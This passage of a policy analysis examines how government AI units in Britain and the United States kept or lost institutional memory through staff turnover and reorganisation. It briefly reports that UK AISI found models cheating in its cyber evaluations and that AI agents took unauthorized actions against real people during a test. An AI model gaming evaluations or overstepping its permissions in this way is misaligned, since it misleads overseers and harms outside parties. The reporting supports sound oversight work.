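In February 2024 the institute reported that it had hired 23 researchers since October and recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and a chief technology officer, Jade Leung. Leung stayed after the renaming, as did Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. All three contributed to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which came out ten months after the name changed and drew on two years of tests.

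The directors changed more often. Adam Beaumont had succeeded Ilott by December 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnikell had contributed to the 2025 trends report, so he already knew the institute's work. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI when the institute was founded.

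Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Ilott now leads that taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August.

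The institute has had at least as much turnover at the top as one would expect in three years, but two of the people who built it, Ilott and Leung, still work on AI in government. A new director can ask them why the early tests took the form they did. Their equivalent in Washington, Elizabeth Kelly, works for Anthropic. It is unclear where Beaumont went, and the institute does not publish a list of researchers who have left, so it may have had less visible losses.

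### Money, size and pay

The Associated Press, in its story for ABC News, puts the US institute's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Even counting the American center's loan, the British institute has about five times as much money and, according to Transformer, more than three times as many staff. The extra money per employee probably goes to computing power, contractors and grants, which all help an office keep its tools running.

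Public headcounts are nearly as scarce in Britain as in the United States. In December 2025, the UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) described the institute's testing team as the biggest in any government-backed AI body. The claim is promotional, but the institute's output makes it plausible. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

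*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has hired these people while paying less than companies do. It links this success to an account from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, of how the commission supported "urgent and specialist recruitment". Lower pay still makes it hard to keep people AI companies also want. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* had eight entries, including a call for people interested in becoming research director.

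### One line of tests, from 2024 to December 2026

The institute's cyber tests are the best evidence of what it kept. Its first technical post, in May 2024, already included some. At that stage evaluators mostly borrowed from public "capture the flag" competitions, in which players solve separate security puzzles. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk dated five days before the renaming, Ghanem (2025) said the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and showed little of how defenders monitor a network. The institute was therefore building its own cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

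The institute kept the idea of testing models on cyber ranges after its name changed, and by March 2026 its staff had run seven models on two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, and the two institutes later tested Kimi K3 on it. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Results for later models followed through the year, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* collects some of them.

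| Model | Range | Runs in which it finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
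| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The last three rows come from a new and harder range, Zero Energy. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted weaknesses. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. An unrelated infrastructure fault prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

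These scores can't be compared directly with those from The Last Ones because the ranges differ. To give the new results a baseline, the staff also ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Zero Energy, and it failed every time. This comparison works only if the testers still have access to the old model and remember how to set it up.

Even on a single range, comparisons over time depend on knowing what else changed. A model usually gets further with more computing power, and the institute found in 2026 that raising the limit on it even changes how fast the whole field appears to advance. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later its estimate was 4.7 months, with a fixed limit on how much text each model could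 process. Someone with only the two numbers could not tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from how the staff calculated it.

Some of the necessary skill is also hard to write down. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a model that finishes a run may have cheated. Staff have to check the record of what the model did to judge whether it solved the problem or got around it. They have written software to help, but someone still has to know which shortcuts a particular range allows. The December report also warned that a setup error had given the models more initial access than staff intended, which anyone repeating the test needs to know.

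Part of the institute's knowledge is held outside government. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the security company SpecterOps' services, quotes the institute thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in the institute's research. A contractor can preserve knowledge when officials leave, as OFTEL's consultants did, but the institute then depends on keeping the contract.

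Outsiders cannot check how many people worked on the tests throughout. The trends report names its contributors, but the December 2026 paper credits only the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. Still, the institute spotted the weaknesses of its early tests, built replacements and then replaced those too, which would have been difficult if most of the group had left at once. One weakness lasted into 2026, when UK AISI acknowledged that its ranges still lacked active defenders and the defensive tools Ghanem had wanted in 2025.

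### The move to the center in July 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT, which was just over three years old. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* said the institute would move to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the AI Taskforce. The two assignments overlap because the new office includes the Cabinet Office's core functions.

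This changed who the institute reported to but not its name. It was probably a bigger risk to the institute's memory than the renaming had been, because Stark found that central agencies lose institutional memory quickly. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argues that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation. She saw its great advantage as being able to consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital strategy. Three departments now have to work out who does what.

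At least one person who knew the institute moved with it. Kanishka Narayan had covered it as a junior minister, and Burnham promoted him to the cabinet as minister for AI, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). He had been at DSIT since September 2025, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* notes, and now works from the Cabinet Office. At the start of December, more than four months after the government announced the end of DSIT, the institute's website still placed the institute there, with a link that would have led outsiders checking who was in charge to an abolished department.

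The early evidence on the move is encouraging. The institute has kept publishing, including about its own mistakes. During a cyber test in the summer, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The staff disclosed this, tightened the security of their tests and in October published an investigation into why one of the models had done it. The new arrangement may also have brought their findings closer to decision-makers. On November 30, a day after the directors' letter arrived, Burnham read a committee of MPs parts of it about companies using AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the exchange. In the American dispute over Anthropic's models a few months earlier, the testers' findings seem to have had far less influence.

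But four months is too short a time to judge a reorganization, because people who dislike it may need longer than that to find other jobs.

### Other British AI units

The UK institute had a strong identity and its own budget, which gave it more protection than other units had. The government created the Office for AI in 2018 to coordinate AI policy, and DSIT later absorbed it into its own policy teams. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, founded the same year, advised on subjects such as bias in algorithms. It lost its outside advisory board in 2023 and became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, also within DSIT, in February 2024.

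The centre's work continued after its name was dropped. When Kyle told MPs that the security institute would not deal with bias, he said his department was handling it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. The centre had started both. Its knowledge of bias was therefore still in DSIT in early 2025, although it is unclear how many of the original staff were. The breakup of the department made the work harder to follow. The Cabinet Office has explained where AI strategy and the security institute are going, but its account of the changes does not mention assurance or bias. Responsibility for online misinformation goes to the culture department.

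The Incubator for AI, a team that develops AI tools for the public sector, has kept its name through several moves. In 2024 Labour transferred it from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, as BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* recounts. It then became part of the Government Digital Service, and both moved to the culture department in 2026. The Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption across the civil service, but its officials will have to go to another department to find out what the incubator's engineers learned about getting officials to use AI.

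### Why did the two institutes fare differently?

Money is the most obvious difference. The British institute has a staff several times larger, so it is more likely to have two people who understand the same test, and one resignation does less damage. It can also pay a contractor to build a range or use computing power to repeat an old experiment.

Both institutes have changed directors repeatedly, but only the American one has had a director leave within days. The British institute has had a co-director under a Labour government who once advised a Conservative prime minister, whereas Collin Burns's past at Anthropic was reportedly one reason he lost the American job.

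The terms of employment also differed. British regulators helped the UK institute hire specialists quickly, while the American institute's recent hiring left it vulnerable to cuts when NIST began dismissing people.

Both countries changed the party in power while their institutes were new, Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. More officials usually leave with a government in the United States than in Britain. The new governments also differed in that Labour's ministers did not object to the institute, while the Trump administration wanted to undo much of Biden's work on AI.

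Any of these differences could explain why one institute still publishes its assessments of new models and the other seems to have stopped, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. The differences also affect one another. A government that values an institute will tend to fund it, leave its managers alone and let it publish, so the bigger budget may be a sign of political support as much as a cause of good institutional memory. The American center's lack of published assessments results at least partly from an order, so its testers may remember as much as their British colleagues do.

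More cases would help separate the effects of budget and politics. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, and some of those must combine a small budget with stable politics, or the reverse. Despite their differences, both institutes lack the power to force a company to hand over a model, so they rely on staff whom the companies trust. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think even the British institute's access is under threat.

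## Why do White House science and AI staff start over so often?

Stark found that institutional memory fades fastest at the center of government, and the White House is an extreme case. The top officials at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leave when the president does, and so do many of the people below them, because they are on loan.

### A permanent office with borrowed staff

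Presidents used to take scientific advice from boards and committees that had no basis in law. Their successors often disbanded these bodies, then found they needed advice and formed new ones, sometimes from what was left of the old ones. Blevins (2023) traces this history in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, written for the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. In 1973 Richard Nixon abolished the White House science office. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that created OSTP, under a director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

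OSTP exists by law, so no president can abolish it without Congress, but each president decides who works there and what they work on. Trump's first-term OSTP had three divisions, and Biden's had six teams. The law also allows up to four associate directors, who need Senate confirmation. *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Blevins and Roan, 2023) found that OSTP had all four at once for only about five of its first 45 years.

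Congress gives OSTP about $8 million a year, which pays for a few dozen people. Other organizations pay for many of the rest.

| Group | Who pays | What happens when the president leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointees | OSTP | They nearly always leave too |
| Career staff | OSTP | They can stay |
| Detailees: civil servants on loan from other agencies | Usually the home agency | They return to their permanent jobs when the loan ends |
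| People on loan from universities, nonprofits or state governments | OSTP, the home organization or both | They go home when the assignment ends |
| Fellows: scientists and engineers, mostly with recent doctorates | Often scientific societies and foundations | They usually leave after a year, whoever is president |

In February 2020, OSTP told the Congressional Research Service that it had 71 people: 21 career staff, 34 detailees, 5 fellows, 4 political appointees, 4 people on loan from outside the federal government and 3 consultants. Only the career staff had jobs at OSTP that were meant to outlast the president.

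Only the political appointees leave because the president does. The loans and fellowships end on their own schedules, but someone has to request replacements, and a new director may want fewer or different people, or may not have arrived yet. An office staffed this way can empty without dismissing anyone. Blevins's figures suggest that this happened long before Trump. OSTP had about 60 detailees and fellows near the end of Bill Clinton's presidency and 30 to 40 detailees a year under George W. Bush. Under Barack Obama, the borrowed staff grew from about 30 to about 70.

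The government does not always lose the knowledge that OSTP loses when staff leave. A detailee who returns to the Energy Department is still a federal employee, and her successor can call her. A fellow who takes a university job is harder to reach and has no duty to help. Successors can also only call on former detailees if the home agencies keep their experts. *OSTP Director Nominee Talks Federal Layoffs and R&D Strategy* (Zhang, 2025) reports that at his February 2025 confirmation hearing, Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee to run OSTP, defended recent layoffs at science agencies as the president's prerogative.

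OSTP also has a source of institutional memory outside the White House. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, does analysis for OSTP on request. It dates from the early 1990s and had about 40 full-time employees in 2022. The National Science Foundation funds it, and the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses has run it since 2003. Its analysts may remember what earlier OSTP teams asked them and what they answered, but they are less likely to know what the director then told the president, or why.

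### The headcounts of 2017, 2021 and 2025

Published figures for OSTP's size use two measures. Some include everyone who works in the office, while others include only the staff on OSTP's own budget and count them in full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent is the amount of work one full-time employee does in a year.

| Date | Everyone in the office | Full-time equivalents on OSTP's budget |
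|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 117 | |
| July 2017 | 35 | |
| 2018 | | 19 |
| February 2020 | 71 | |
| Fiscal year 2022 | | 26 |
| October 2022 | 136 | |
| Fiscal year 2025 | | 24 |
| Fiscal year 2026 | | 33 (estimate) |

The 2017 drop in OSTP staff is the best documented. Vice reported the 2016 figure, which included 19 fellows. The American Geosciences Institute (2017) got the figure for July 2017, when OSTP still had no director, from an administration official. CBS News reported that staff fell from 135 to 45, and a White House official told CBS that the team had "naturally" streamlined. When the last three people in the science division left that summer, an official told Grant, a reporter for The Scientist, that their agreed terms had run out.

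That may well be true, but expired terms do not explain why OSTP did not replace the people who left. The losses were also uneven. E&E News' *Climate, energy jobs vanish at science office* used staffing records from a freedom of information request to show that OSTP had lost most of its energy and environment staff, including nearly everyone who worked only on climate change. Expired staff loans explain some of this, and a decision about which subjects mattered probably explains much of the rest.

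There seems to be no count from 2021 itself. OSTP had 71 people in February 2020 and 136 in October 2022, so at least 65 of the later group were new. If only the career staff had stayed, 115 would have been new. A growing office can therefore have nearly as little institutional memory as a shrinking one, although it has more people to rebuild that memory. Biden's OSTP also lost its first director, Eric Lander, who resigned in February 2022 after complaints of bullying. The Senate did not confirm his successor, Arati Prabhakar, until that September.

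For 2025, only a count of OSTP's own staff is available. A budget document from the House Science Committee (2026) gives 24 full-time equivalents for that fiscal year, which included nearly four months of Biden's presidency. OSTP had expected 42 for 2023, but its estimates tend to be high. For 2022, it expected 33 and had 26. OSTP's own staff may have shrunk somewhat, but without a count of borrowed staff, it is impossible to say whether the whole office shrank as sharply as in 2017.

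Since 1993, OSTP has mostly had between 19 and 36 staff on its own budget, while its total staff has ranged from 35 to 136. Most of the variation therefore comes from borrowed staff, whom a president can stop replacing without firing anyone or needing a vote in Congress.

### The National AI Initiative Office

The White House had few AI policy staff in 2017, and it lost nearly all of them that year. Under Obama, the White House chief technology officer, who works within OSTP, had a staff of about 24. By the last week of March 2017, Trump had named one person to that office, Michael Kratsios, according to the Benton Institute's *Is President Trump Eliminating the White House Science and Tech Office?* In February 2019, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Initiative. A year later, Kratsios and his deputy, the computer scientist Lynne Parker, signed a joint letter on its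 progress, MeriTalk reported.

Congress then tried to make the arrangement permanent through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 and required OSTP to have a National AI Initiative Office. ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office* reported the office's creation days before Trump left the White House. The office was to be the government's point of contact on AI and to spread tools, practices and expertise among the agencies, duties close to those one would give an office of institutional memory.

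Congress gave the National AI Initiative Office no budget. Other agencies were supposed to contribute money, and the law required OSTP to send Congress a yearly estimate of what the office needed. Blevins and Roan looked for the estimate in the 2023 budget documents and did not find it. Older coordination offices were better funded. In 2020, agencies contributed $2.9 million to the one for nanotechnology and $8.1 million to the one for climate research.

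For most of its first two years the AI office had the equivalent of three full-time employees, all on loan, according to the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that the same law created. In May 2023 the committee recommended at least six permanent full-time employees. As with OSTP, the law required the office to exist but did not ensure that its staff would stay. Its last director under Biden, Deirdre Mulligan, was also the principal deputy chief technology officer, according to an archived page from his White House.

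It is unclear what became of the office after January 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, lists it among ten bodies that oversee or advise on federal AI, with a director and staff on loan from other agencies. But GAO took its descriptions largely from laws, charters and websites. The list also describes an AI subcommittee as helping to make the federal workforce more diverse, a goal the administration had rejected months earlier. So although the office probably still existed formally, the entry is weak evidence that anyone worked there. OSTP officials declined to meet GAO's reviewers but sent written comments.

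In January 2026 the House Science Committee held a hearing that was partly about renewing the 2020 law. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the committee's background paper for the hearing, credits OSTP with coordinating the AI initiative and does not mention the initiative's own office in that passage. The president has a legal duty to run the initiative through that office until January 2031.

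Other parts of the 2020 law have lasted better. It required the National Science Foundation to study whether the government could give academic researchers shared access to computing power and data. The foundation launched a pilot in 2024, under Biden. Trump's AI Action Plan called for building on it, and the foundation has since announced a permanent operations center. The project has survived two changes of party because the people running it worked at an agency with its own money and staff, most of whom stay when a new president takes office.

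### What Parker and Kratsios brought back

Parker and Kratsios, who helped set up this system, returned for Trump's second term. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as director of OSTP on March 25, 2025. TechTarget reported that Trump named Parker counselor to Kratsios and executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. She had already stayed on through one change of administration, serving under both Trump and Biden as deputy chief technology officer and as the AI office's founding director.

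They knew why the 2020 law took the form it did, which agencies had cooperated with the first AI initiative and where that initiative had stalled. Most new White House teams have to work this out from files, but the outgoing president's papers go to the National Archives the day he leaves office. Parker was especially valuable because she had seen a handover between parties from the inside.

The second term did start faster. After Trump took office in 2017, his White House took 25 months to produce an executive order on AI. In 2025 he signed one in his first week, and by July 23 OSTP had led the drafting of an AI Action Plan, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. The comparison shows that the returning officials' experience did not slow them down, but not that it sped them up, because AI was a far bigger political issue in 2025 than in 2017 and newcomers did much of the work.

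Their return could not restore the teams they had led, and both had missed the work on Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, and White House staff spent over a year finding out which ones the agencies could carry out. Kratsios was working in the private sector at the time, and Parker had left government before the order. The people who had learned those lessons mostly left with Biden, and Trump canceled the order in January 2025. The Action Plan also gives agencies dozens of tasks. Its drafters could have found it useful to know which deadlines the agencies had missed, even if they rejected all of Biden's goals.

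Returning officials also remember selectively. Kratsios and Parker knew the first Trump term best, which was also the period the new administration was most willing to hear about.

### The AI advisers of 2025 and 2026

Advisers also came and went within Trump's second term.

| Adviser | Job | In post | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | AI adviser at OSTP and a main drafter of the AI Action Plan | April to August 2025 | Unclear |
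| David Sacks | White House "AI and crypto czar" | January 2025 to early 2026 | Nobody at first, then Jay Clayton from October 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House adviser on AI | Early 2025 to June 2026 (planned departure) | Ryan Baasch, for at least some of the work |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | August 2025 to November 2026 | Clayton for now, then Kirsten Davies if the Senate confirms her |

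Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the handover from Sacks and Krishnan in June 2026. Baasch, who works at the National Economic Council, was "carrying the torch" for them. He had worked with both to persuade Congress to override state AI laws, so he knew which members had objected and why. On that subject at least, the White House had the kind of overlap that Kathy Melling's successors lacked. Sacks could also still be consulted, because he stayed on the president's science council, which he had been co-chairing.

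His old post was harder to replace. Influence over AI policy passed to senior officials with other jobs, including the commerce and Treasury secretaries and the White House chief of staff. They disagreed, and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. The dispute over Anthropic's models happened during this period. A single adviser might not have changed its outcome, but someone working on AI full-time would at least have known whom to ask about the US institute's test results.

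By the end of September Trump wanted to fill the AI czar post within days, and he told Curi that Jay Clayton would be good at it (*Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026). Clayton had been director of national intelligence for less than three months. Officials were discussing whether he could do both jobs at once, according to CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that by October 4 Trump had chosen him and put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI.

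*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes someone who called Clayton "hyper-competent and a problem-solver". Those qualities would help him learn the job quickly, but he would still need someone to teach him, and Sacks had left the post months earlier.

Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, left next. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported around November 20 that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would succeed him. Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run the office until the Senate confirmed her, which gave him a third job. This may reduce the number of handovers, since the same person now hears about AI, cyberattacks and foreign intelligence, but if he leaves, three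 offices will lose their head on the same day.

None of these changes meant losing working staff. The national cyber director runs an office set up by law, and Cairncross's staff do not leave just because he does. They can brief Clayton, and later Davies. But Sacks and Krishnan were personal advisers, and much of what they knew about companies' private positions will have left with them unless they told someone like Baasch.

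Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was due to leave in June. Officials in that role keep track of what an office has promised and what it has already tried. Axios wrote that his exit would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. If he left as planned, the cyber office lost its policy chief and its director within about half a year, and a temporary head with two other jobs would struggle to piece together what they knew.

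Cairncross's exit also affects the US institute. Three of its officials were due to leave for the White House, where he was to be one of their two bosses. If they have moved, they now have to explain their work to another newcomer.

### Is the turnover a fault?

Much of the turnover is justified, because a president wins an election partly by promising different policies, and advisers who disagree with them would serve him badly. In October 2022, Biden's OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles for protecting the public from automated systems. When Trump won, the staff who wrote it had no claim to stay and keep promoting it. The same applies to Baasch, whose campaign against state AI laws the next president may want to drop.

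OSTP also does work that depends little on who won the election. Each year it helps the White House budget office set research priorities, then reviews what the agencies propose to spend. It keeps dozens of interagency committees running. Congress has given it jobs that take years, such as getting every research agency to ask scientists the same questions about foreign funding. OSTP's interagency council issued guidance on this in January 2022 and draft forms that August, but the final forms had not appeared by July 2023. Universities have to fill in the forms under any president. A new team that doesn't know why the drafters chose a definition may reopen an argument that took a year to settle.

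The National AI Initiative Office belongs in this second group. Whether an administration wants to speed up AI or restrain it, it benefits from knowing which agency has already built a tool or which one bought a system that failed.

Advocates of a stronger OSTP have argued since at least 2004 that it needs more career staff, who would preserve this kind of knowledge and help a new administration move faster. They point to the White House budget office, whose career experts serve presidents of both parties. Blevins and Roan are cautious about the comparison because the budget office has much broader duties. The budget office also asked for 533 full-time-equivalent staff for 2024, while OSTP asked for 42.

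A better objection in the case of AI is that expertise dates quickly. A career official hired in 2016 would know how the agencies work, but unless she had kept up with the field, she would know little about the models of 2026. Borrowed staff arrive with current knowledge and leave before it is out of date, but their funding can raise concerns about conflicts of interest. During Biden's term, critics objected that money from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had helped pay for people at OSTP through a nonprofit, when he had interests in the policies they worked on. Schmidt's organization denied any undue influence and called OSTP "chronically underfunded".

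These arguments are about different kinds of knowledge, so OSTP could reasonably keep rotating its technical experts while assigning a few career officials to keep track of what the agencies have tried. The president would still be free to choose every adviser who shapes policy. The advisory committee proposed a similarly small permanent staff of six for the AI office.

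## What happened to AI teams in other US agencies?

The White House can borrow experts only from agencies that still have them, and most large agencies shrank in 2025. The Defense Department has the longest record, because it has been setting up AI offices since 2018 and has merged, moved and renamed them several times.

### How the Pentagon built one AI office out of several

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 and put it under the department's chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and worked on problems such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance. In December 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence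 Office (CDAO), which would report directly to her. By June 2022 the CDAO had taken in the center, the department's data office, a small team of software engineers called the Defense Digital Service, and Advana, a platform that gathers data from across the military.

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | CDAO absorbs the earlier teams | Name, reporting line, makeup of teams |
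| First half of 2025 | Senior officials and technical staff leave | Staff |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon halts a planned $15 billion set of contracts for Advana | Money |
| August 2025 | CDAO moves under the undersecretary for research and engineering | Reporting line |
| January 2026 | The Pentagon splits Advana into three programs | Structure, name of the main platform |
| November 2026 | CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office | Name |

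Breaking Defense (2022) reported that staff from the center, the Defense Digital Service and Advana were expected to stay after the 2022 merger but would be spread through the new office. Broekema's point about jointly held lessons applies here, since spreading a team out can lose such lessons even if nobody resigns. Some leaders did leave just before the merger. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the Pentagon's chief data officer, David Spirk, was leaving. JAIC (2022) announced that William Streilein had joined the center from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in March as its new chief technology officer. He then became CDAO's first chief technology officer, with about three months' experience of the center.

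Advana, the system most people were using, evidently came through the merger well and had more than 72,000 users by 2023. It is less clear what happened to the center's own platform, which JAIC's *Joint Common Foundation (JCF)* describes as a secure cloud service where teams across the department could build and experiment with AI. There also seems to be no public account of what CDAO did with the lessons from the center's early projects.

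### The departures of 2025

By May 2025, CDAO had lost or was about to lose its deputies for mission analytics and command-and-control software, its acting deputy for acquisitions, and the official who ran its experiments with military commanders. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported that the office had not publicly named successors for them or for the heads of Advana and algorithmic warfare.

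Margie Palmieri left CDAO in August. She had been deputy chief almost since the office's creation and had run it several times between permanent chiefs, most recently during the change of administration. Probably few people knew as much about how the merged teams came to fit together. MeriTalk reported that her acting successor came from the Army staff. Douglas Matty, whom the administration had appointed to lead the office in April, moved to a missile defense project in December, and Andrew Mapes, a former career intelligence officer, filled in.

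CDAO also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that this had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff (*Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*). That could be true, but CDAO would not say where the directorate's people and duties had gone. Streilein is back at Lincoln Laboratory, which does much of its work for the Defense Department, so the Pentagon can still consult him.

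Officials disagree about why so many people left. Some who spoke to DefenseScoop blamed the administration's staff cuts, while others chose to go. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025), Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said he thought good engineers had left because the office was not turning its work into things the military could use. He had joined the Pentagon only on May 20, after many of them had gone, and he acknowledged that he knew the office's history mostly from outside.

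Nobody has published a count of the AI staff the Pentagon lost, and the Pentagon may not be able to produce one. DefenseScoop reported that GAO had earlier found the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce.

### What the cuts did to Advana

The work on Advana is the best-documented case of interruption. Demand had outgrown the platform, so in June 2024 CDAO paused new development to strengthen the underlying system. It planned to bring in more companies through contracts worth up to $15 billion over ten years. Then, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), CDAO lost two top architects and their supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". The article does not make clear whether the percentage refers to all of CDAO or only the Advana team, but its mention of "the loss of a few staffers" fits the team better.

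Upgrades were repeatedly delayed, and in July 2025 the Pentagon put the contracts on hold. Buying software could not replace the missing staff, because adding a single data source can take months of security review and someone has to know which command holds which data. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," one defense official told Defense One. In isolated cases, officers had gone back to requesting data by phone and email. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction unfounded, and a person familiar with the contracts attributed the cuts in contractor staff to normal transitions. Most of the critics were anonymous, but the delays and the paused contracts are on record.

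In a May 2026 audit, the inspector general of the Department of War (DoW), the administration's name for the Defense Department, examined how Advana takes in data from other systems. *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) found that 78 of the 387 nonfinancial systems feeding Advana had no data-sharing agreement. These agreements record who must check the data and what restrictions apply, so they are a written form of institutional memory. Of 29 people with special powers to change how Advana's connections to other systems worked, 26 had faulty or incomplete access forms.

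CDAO officials partly blamed high turnover and staff shortages, an explanation that officials under audit have a reason to prefer. They also said they had not thought the relevant NIST security standard applied to every system. Turnover probably made poor records harder to fix, but it did not create all of them, because some of the lapses were much older than the 2025 departures. One system had been sending data since November 2021 but did not get an agreement until October 2024, during the audit. Some contractors' forms showed access that should have expired years earlier, in one case in May 2019.

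The auditors did identify one problem that turnover causes directly. Advana automatically closed accounts that went unused for 180 days. Otherwise, the user or the user's supervisor had to ask for an account to be closed, and a new supervisor might not know that the user had access. The auditors recommended regular account reviews, and CDAO agreed. CDAO rejected their recommendation to write the 78 missing agreements and planned instead to reduce the number of systems that needed agreements.

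By then, the Department of War's January 2026 memo *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* had split the Advana platform into three programs. The shared data layer became the War Data Platform and stayed with CDAO. The financial part was to return to the comptroller's office, which had created Advana as an accounting tool and may still have had people who understood it.

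In June 2026 the Pentagon hired Accenture Federal Services to integrate the War Data Platform, for up to $821 million over five years. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reports that at least two former CDAO officials now work for the company. It is unclear whether they work on this contract. One former senior defense official objected that the award went to "many of the same people" responsible for Advana's earlier failures. That is a reasonable complaint about performance, but rehiring the same people would help preserve institutional memory. Booz Allen Hamilton, the main contractor for Advana, was due to stay until early 2027. If neither contract has changed, the two companies have had several months to hand over the work.

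Cameron Stanley, who now runs the office, says the new platform took in dozens of extra data feeds during a recent military operation. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is some evidence that people there can still do work that Defense One's sources feared nobody could. The number of people using commercial AI tools at the Pentagon has also grown, from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million six months later, according to Fortune (2026). Giving staff a company's chatbot takes much less knowledge of the department than connecting its databases, so this growth is weak evidence that CDAO kept its expertise.

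### A lower rank and then a new name

When CDAO moved under Michael in August 2025, it stopped reporting to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the Joint AI Center's first director, thought the move signaled to the military that AI was not a priority. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had also once reported to the same undersecretary's office, and senior officials reportedly felt that this reduced its influence. Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

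Mapes told Federal News Network for *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had instead made CDAO more prominent and let it work faster. Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, also saw some sense in putting these offices together. He recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* that the Pentagon had created so many of them that it "became confusing". But the move came so soon after the departures that nobody can separate the effects of the two.

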